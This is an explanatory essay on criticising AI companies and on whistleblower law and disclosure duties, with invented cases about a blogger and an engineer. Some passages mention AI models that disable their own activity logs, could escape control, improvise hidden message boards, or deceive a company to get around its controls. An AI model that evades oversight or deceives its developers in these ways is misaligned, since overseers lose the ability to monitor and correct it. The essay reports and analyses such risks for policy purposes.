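A related dispute on LessWrong concerned a post about how to think about enemies, which used the environmental group Greenpeace as an example. A commenter objected to the post's unsupported accusations. He argued that strict norms make criticism better without making it less harsh, so a community that enforces them probably does more damage to a bad organisation. The author replied that the community had already made mistakes because it was unclear about who its enemies were. It had supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with introductions, staff and research despite feeling uneasy about all three, and the author said it would not have done so if it had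 regarded them as enemies.

The two positions are easier to combine than the thread suggests. The author wanted people to be quicker to call an organisation an enemy but to stay cordial and professional towards it. Someone who has decided a company is dangerous can still check the dates in a post about it. But people who think of a company as an enemy may be less inclined to check, because a false accusation against an enemy feels less serious.

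### Whether pressure punishes companies that listen

Rob Wiblin, the podcast host, argued in late 2026 that AI companies needed much more public pressure. He said that governments may respond too slowly to a crisis, while companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave. He thought such pressure had achieved a remarkable amount given how few people had worked on it. He wanted employees to object openly, journalists to dig up more information, and well-informed outsiders to explain what the companies were doing wrong.

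His first example was a draft federal law that Anthropic had privately sent to congressional offices. To stop a company from training a dangerous model, the Commerce Secretary would have had to convince a single federal court in Washington that catastrophic harm was imminent. Any order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden important parts of state AI laws. Critics attacked the draft after it leaked, and within days Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the section on state law, though he defended the draft's aims. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz still found the position unacceptable. Wiblin noted that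 Anthropic had not offered to let states halt a model themselves, the concession that critics cared about most.

Critics with limited time will go where they expect results, so a company that answers its critics may attract more of them. If their criticism drives away recruits and customers, a rival that ignores its critics gains, and the company's executives might conclude that answering was a mistake.

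#### The November 2026 statement

The campaign that best fits this worry began on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories at the start, including people who want AI development to speed up and people who want it to stop. Samin signed, as did Leahy and Spartz, who had both faced forum criticism in 2023.

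The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that the center "joined" a coalition, although the statement's contact addresses belong to the center. The center should have been plainer about its role, since it was asking others for candour.

The signatories concede that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. They single out Anthropic because, they say, it alone presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to its own words, and some of the charges are easy to check. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that in February the company removed a commitment to pause development on its own if safety measures were inadequate. In its share-offering documents, Anthropic also described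 a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. "Quietly" is a poor description of the February change, because Anthropic published it. However, Samin had accused the company of dropping earlier commitments without openly saying so.

The conclusion has the same fault that Ngo found in Samin's title. If a safe company is one that poses no serious risk of catastrophe, no frontier developer qualifies. Amodei himself has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. If a safe company is one that is safer than its competitors, the statement contains no comparison. Soares used a clearer standard in his post the next day, asking whether Anthropic was acting as its leaders' own beliefs required. He argued that anyone who builds superintelligence to keep it out of worse hands must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary.

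Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement, according to The National, but it had already answered similar complaints. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, a spokesperson claimed the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei later replied at length to Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had listed nine reasons to doubt the company, including $500 billion in computing deals and the abandoned commitment to pause. In response, Amodei pointed to decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour: supporting California's SB 53, delaying the release of its Mythos model, clashing with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to China-based companies. Mowshowitz agreed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on thezvi that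 the losses were substantial. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still develop AI faster than is safe.

#### Do the companies that listen suffer most?

The evidence for this is mixed. The statement targeted Anthropic because of its safety claims, and a company that had never made any would not have faced that charge. But Wiblin criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same episode, and an OpenAI employee in the discussion of Samin's post pointed out that his company got plenty of critical press. OpenAI also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers after public criticism in 2024, so Anthropic is not the only company that responds to criticism.

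There is little sign that the statement cost Anthropic much money. The company raised $81.3 billion in its offering, according to Mint, although most investors had presumably decided before the statement appeared. An effect on recruitment would matter more and take longer to show. The critics would probably be content if safety-minded engineers turned Anthropic down for an outside evaluator or a government institute, but if those engineers joined a less careful rival, the critics would have made things worse by their own standards.

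Pressure on individuals carries a greater risk of punishing those who listen to criticism. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argues for publicly naming safety-minded people who join the companies. She says in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that she called Joe Carlsmith "a sellout". On LessWrong, Carlsmith had explained his move to Anthropic and answered hard questions about his shares. Elmore is entitled to think his decision was wrong, but a researcher who sees him criticized this way may decide to take a similar job without discussing it publicly, leaving nobody able to ask about their shares.

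Critics can reduce this problem without going easier on anyone. They can ask every company the same question on the same day, publish who answered, and say when a company has fixed something. Mowshowitz disagreed with parts of Amodei's reply to Calvin, but praised him for answering directly and in detail, and asked for more such replies from everyone. An executive who reads that has slightly more reason to answer the next critic.

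### One allegation from source to removal request

Suppose two employees of an invented company, Northgate, tell Priya, who blogs about AI safety, that the company released a model without testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. She asks each of them how they know. One saw the company's internal list of tests on the day of the release, 3 March. The other heard about it from the first, so Priya has only one source. She finds that Northgate published its safety report on 14 March, which fits their account but doesn't prove it. She changes her draft to say that Northgate released the model "before finishing" its tests, because the list her source saw was incomplete rather than empty.

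On Monday she sends Northgate the exact sentences she plans to publish and asks for an answer by Thursday evening. She leaves out anything that could reveal who saw the list. The company asks for two weeks. When she asks what it will provide, its press officer promises the test records by noon on Friday, and she agrees to wait until then. The records show that Northgate had finished nine of its twelve biological tests before the release and completed the other three on 11 March, with no alarming results.

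Priya publishes on Friday afternoon. She writes that Northgate released the model with three of twelve tests unfinished, cites its records, and prints the company's statement that the remaining tests were optional. In a separate paragraph, she gives her opinion that the release was reckless because nobody could have known on 3 March what the last three tests would find. She also quotes one test question to show how serious the subject is.

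A week later, a commenter who works at Northgate points out that one of the three late tests repeated an earlier one. Priya confirms this with the company and changes "three" to "two". She puts a dated note at the top of the post and tells the two newsletters that had published the old figure. She doesn't change her opinion, because two tests were still missing.

Then Northgate's lawyer asks the forum to delete the post as defamatory and a breach of confidence. The moderators ask which sentences are false and which are secret. The lawyer objects to the word "reckless" and to the quoted test question. The moderators leave "reckless" because it is an opinion about facts that Northgate supplied. But a developer could train a model to pass the test, and a malicious reader might learn something from the question, so the moderators ask Priya to replace it with a general description, and she does.

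The lawyer writes again to say that Northgate still wants the whole post removed. One moderator owns Northgate shares and leaves the decision to her colleagues. They refuse to remove the post, and add a note under it saying that the company asked for its deletion and that the author removed one test question.

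## Whistleblower protection and duties to disclose

In the Northgate example, Priya could write about the unfinished tests only because an employee was willing to tell her. Lawmakers can make the public less dependent on that willingness. They can give employees a right to speak, which bars a company from punishing them for certain reports. They can also give the company a duty to disclose, which requires it to publish information or send it to the government even if nobody inside complains.

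A right to speak achieves little on its own because it depends on someone noticing a danger and risking a career to report it, and the official who receives the report may have no rule to enforce. A duty to disclose is also weak on its own because the company writes the disclosure. If the company reports that a model passed its safety tests, outsiders can't tell whether it left out failures, but the engineer who ran the tests can. The duty also helps the engineer, because most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking. Once a company is legally required to report accidents, an employee who reveals an unreported one is reporting a violation.

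Speaking out can also lead to new duties. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, members of both parties in Congress called for new rules and OpenAI backed mandatory national safety requirements, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Recent break-ins by AI agents into outside systems also contributed, and six House members had already proposed compulsory security audits in July.

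### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called Right to Warn. Eleven of them worked at OpenAI or had done so, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. The other two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

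1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise such concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
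4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The argument behind these principles has three main premises. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not. One example is the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

The second premise is that companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments, and none to share it with the public. That was a fair description of American law in June 2024, but California has since imposed some duties to disclose to both.

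The third premise, that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity while many AI risks are lawful, is too broad. New York protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and British law also covers dangers to health and safety, as IBTimes UK notes. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, described protections that apply even when no law has been broken as common. But the premise was right about California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers only violations of law.

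Together, the premises make a good case for letting employees tell somebody outside the company, but they don't show that this should be the public. The signatories partly accepted this by agreeing that employees should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. They did not define when such a process has "failed", so an engineer may disagree about whether it did with the managers who heard her concern and rejected it.

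#### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. This argument is stronger against public disclosure than against reports to officials. As Whistleblower Network News points out, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a law enforcement or regulatory agency. But that protection covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it doesn't cover the dangers that worried the letter's signatories but broke no law.

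Much of what an employee might want to reveal is not a trade secret. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, gives the examples of internal discussions and safety measures with no competitive value.

Some safety information is dangerous to disclose even if it isn't a trade secret. A detailed account of how a model escaped from its test environment could help someone repeat the escape, and a government office that collects such accounts is an attractive target for spies. Both risks are reasons to limit who reads a report and to leave out working details when they aren't needed.

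Employees can also be wrong, as when an engineer sees a failed test but doesn't know that another team has fixed the fault. Whistleblower laws usually protect her anyway if her belief was reasonable. A law that protected only correct warnings would deter anyone who was unsure, which with a new technology is nearly everyone, though a company may find the broader protection too generous. The harm from a mistake depends on who hears it, because a regulator can ask the company for the later test result, whereas a false alarm on social media may reach millions of people before anyone corrects it.

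### The law in December 2026

Three sets of rules matter most for employees of the leading companies. One of them, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still a bill.

| | California's SB 53 and Labor Code | Federal bill | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Certain safety staff for reports of danger; all employees for reports of violations | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others |
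| For reporting what? | Catastrophic dangers; violations of law | AI security vulnerabilities; violations of federal law involving AI; serious dangers the company failed to address | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| To whom? | Managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, California's attorney general, federal authorities | Managers and colleagues with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The company's internal channel, national or EU authorities, and in limited cases the public |
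| With what remedy? | Lawsuit, court order against retaliation, legal fees; state fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Set by each country; the employer must justify the penalty |

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires AI developers to disclose information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

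These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. If a company redacts a document it must publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. This rule is stricter than evaluators' contracts that allow unmarked redactions.

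Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they result in death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public would not see the report, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

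The law gives its broadest right to speak to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

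LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include only a few members of the safety team, or it could extend to anyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) can lead to an incident. LawAI also notes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, whereas New York's law covers serious harm to even one person. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

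That title is an overstatement, because every employee may report a violation of SB 53 itself. If a company publishes a misleading summary of its tests or ignores its own framework, an engineer on any team can tell the attorney general. LawAI considers this the law's main success. Before SB 53, no law protected employees who wanted to correct their employer's statements about its safety framework.

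An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report contributed to the penalty, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same penalty without the report. This is a much heavier burden than the school board faced in *Mt. Healthy*, and it would matter in a mixed-motive case, which OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals may be. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff.

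A company that breaks its disclosure duties can owe up to $1 million per violation, but the state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000. That fine would be too small to deter a frontier company, so deterrence depends on employees being willing to sue.

#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

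The bill would protect workers in every state, including contractors. Companies could not use contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but identify several gaps. Staff of an outside evaluator would usually have no protection against the AI company they were testing, because they work for someone else. The bill doesn't cover violations of state law, so it would not protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53. It also doesn't mention equity, although losing shares may be the worst part of a dismissal for a senior researcher.

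Gitau and colleagues' most important objection is to the definition of an AI violation, which protects an employee who reports a danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. She would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could cite almost any response, such as a single meeting, as evidence that she had no protection. Gitau and colleagues found no similar requirement in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete this one.

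Advocates also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, though the bill does not include them. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum.

Congress is also considering federal duties to disclose. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their most capable models, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The July version would have moved California's frontier safety rules to the federal level. A revised version, out by December, would have left stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

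#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act itself. Since November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has run a confidential online channel for reports. The directive does not protect people who report a danger that involves no breach of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a dangerous project that would be lawful in most of the United States may break the law in Europe.

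The directive has two advantages over the American rules. It covers contractors, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower, so an evaluator's staff have a much better chance of protection. It also protects some disclosures to the public, and the appendix for European staff in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the circumstances. An employee may go to the media if she has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit, normally three months. She may also do so if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that telling an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

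These conditions offer a workable way to define a "failed" process in the Right to Warn letter, because it is easier to check whether a deadline was missed than whether managers took a concern seriously. However, they are of little use to most staff at the leading companies. An engineer working in San Francisco under a California contract could send a report to the AI Office, but would probably struggle to use European employment protections to challenge a dismissal.

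### What companies publish about their own channels

Most employees with a concern go to their employer first. Three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC in 2021 had done so, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. AIWI also cites a figure that 95% of retaliation cases involved people who first reported internally. Most people report internally, and an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so this figure isn't the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation. Still, it gives employees good reason to want to read the rules before reporting internally.

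In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that such policies contain no trade secrets and that businesses as different as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML publish theirs. The Information reports that one AI company, which it does not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. The letter's contents are not public, but if it threatened legal action merely because AIWI had asked for openness, it was an attempt to suppress criticism.

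OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page version, which AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the most comprehensive among frontier companies. OpenAI tells staff that they may always report to an outside authority without notifying the company, and offers an anonymous line for internal reports. A compliance team reviews safety concerns and can pass them to a committee of the board. OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation, and warns that employees may not be fully satisfied with the outcome.

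AIWI found that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. The policy did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, and it was unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate. The policy listed unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct nine months before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in October 2026. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it had rules on the subject. But the policy doesn't name any apps or explain what staff may tell an evaluator, so it doesn't settle whether the rules were clear.

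Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Other misconduct falls under unpublished policies. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern him. Both are co-founders, which makes them poorly placed to handle complaints about the founders' decisions. AIWI praised Anthropic for committing to monitor how well the channel works, which no other frontier company had done publicly.

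A policy like Anthropic's also protects less when the company loosens its commitments. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so an employee could no longer report a failure to pause as a breach. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such commitments.

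As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google said in a questionnaire response, recorded in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing. Outsiders, including job applicants, can't judge those internal policies.

#### Scores in the AI Safety Index

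The Future of Life Institute also asks about whistleblowing for its regular ranking of AI companies. In the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas.

| | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | B- |
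| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |

The governance grade combines four indicators, not just whistleblowing. Anthropic did better than OpenAI on governance, although AIWI considered OpenAI's whistleblowing policy more comprehensive. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and partly on what companies choose to reveal. The institute also has a history with two of the companies. Its co-founder Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI subpoenaed the institute in 2025.

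#### Whether staff know the rules

No published survey seems to measure how many employees know their company's policy. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and concluded that a large share did not know or understand the internal channels. AIWI gives no sample size or percentage, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually dissatisfied. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

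AIWI has also opened a larger anonymous survey to staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It plans to check that respondents work at these companies by controlling how they reach the questionnaire. It also plans to publish a report without ranking the companies. The report would be more useful if it included how many people AIWI invited and how many answered. The survey could also include a few factual questions, such as whether employees may contact a regulator without telling their manager, since people often overestimate how well they know a policy.

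Some insiders avoid the official channels. AIWI has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of people who raised concerns, and found that in the past year anonymous reports through journalists far outnumbered public ones. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a report to a journalist.

### One warning, four listeners

Suppose Elena works on training efficiency at a large AI company in San Francisco that is about to start a big training run. She has seen a smaller version of the model switch off its own activity log in 7 of 50 trials, and she thinks the full-size model could escape the company's control. No law forbids the run, and the company's published safety framework does not mention logging.

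Elena first tells her manager, who takes her off the project. Her job is to make training cheaper, so a court might decide that she is not a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law wouldn't protect her then either, because she has not reported a violation. A colleague on the safety team who gave the same warning would have a good claim, provided she reasonably believed that the model posed a specific danger of catastrophe. The federal bill would cover both women if it passed, but the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond to the danger because it had only just learned of it.

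Elena then contacts California's attorney general. This doesn't change her legal position, and the attorney general has no clear power to stop a lawful run. But if the company's framework promised not to start a large run until it had fixed any fault in its logging, starting the run would violate SB 53. Elena could then report it whatever her job was, and the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million.

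Next she describes the trials to an outside evaluator working in the building. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so she depends on the company's permission. Under Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with METR, staff may share confidential information with the evaluator. At a company without such an agreement, she could be fired for the conversation. The evaluator could pass the warning to the attorney general, but SB 53 would not protect the evaluator if the company responded by ending its access.

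Finally, Elena posts the test result on X. SB 53 does not protect her, the federal bill would not either, and the company can dismiss her and sue her for breaching her confidentiality agreement. An engineer in Paris would be more likely to be protected if she had reported the fault to the authorities three months earlier and they had done nothing, though she would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaking the AI Act. It would be safer for Elena to resign, as Coxon did, and call the run reckless without mentioning the trials. She can do that if she has not signed a non-disparagement clause, but her readers will not be able to check whether she is right.
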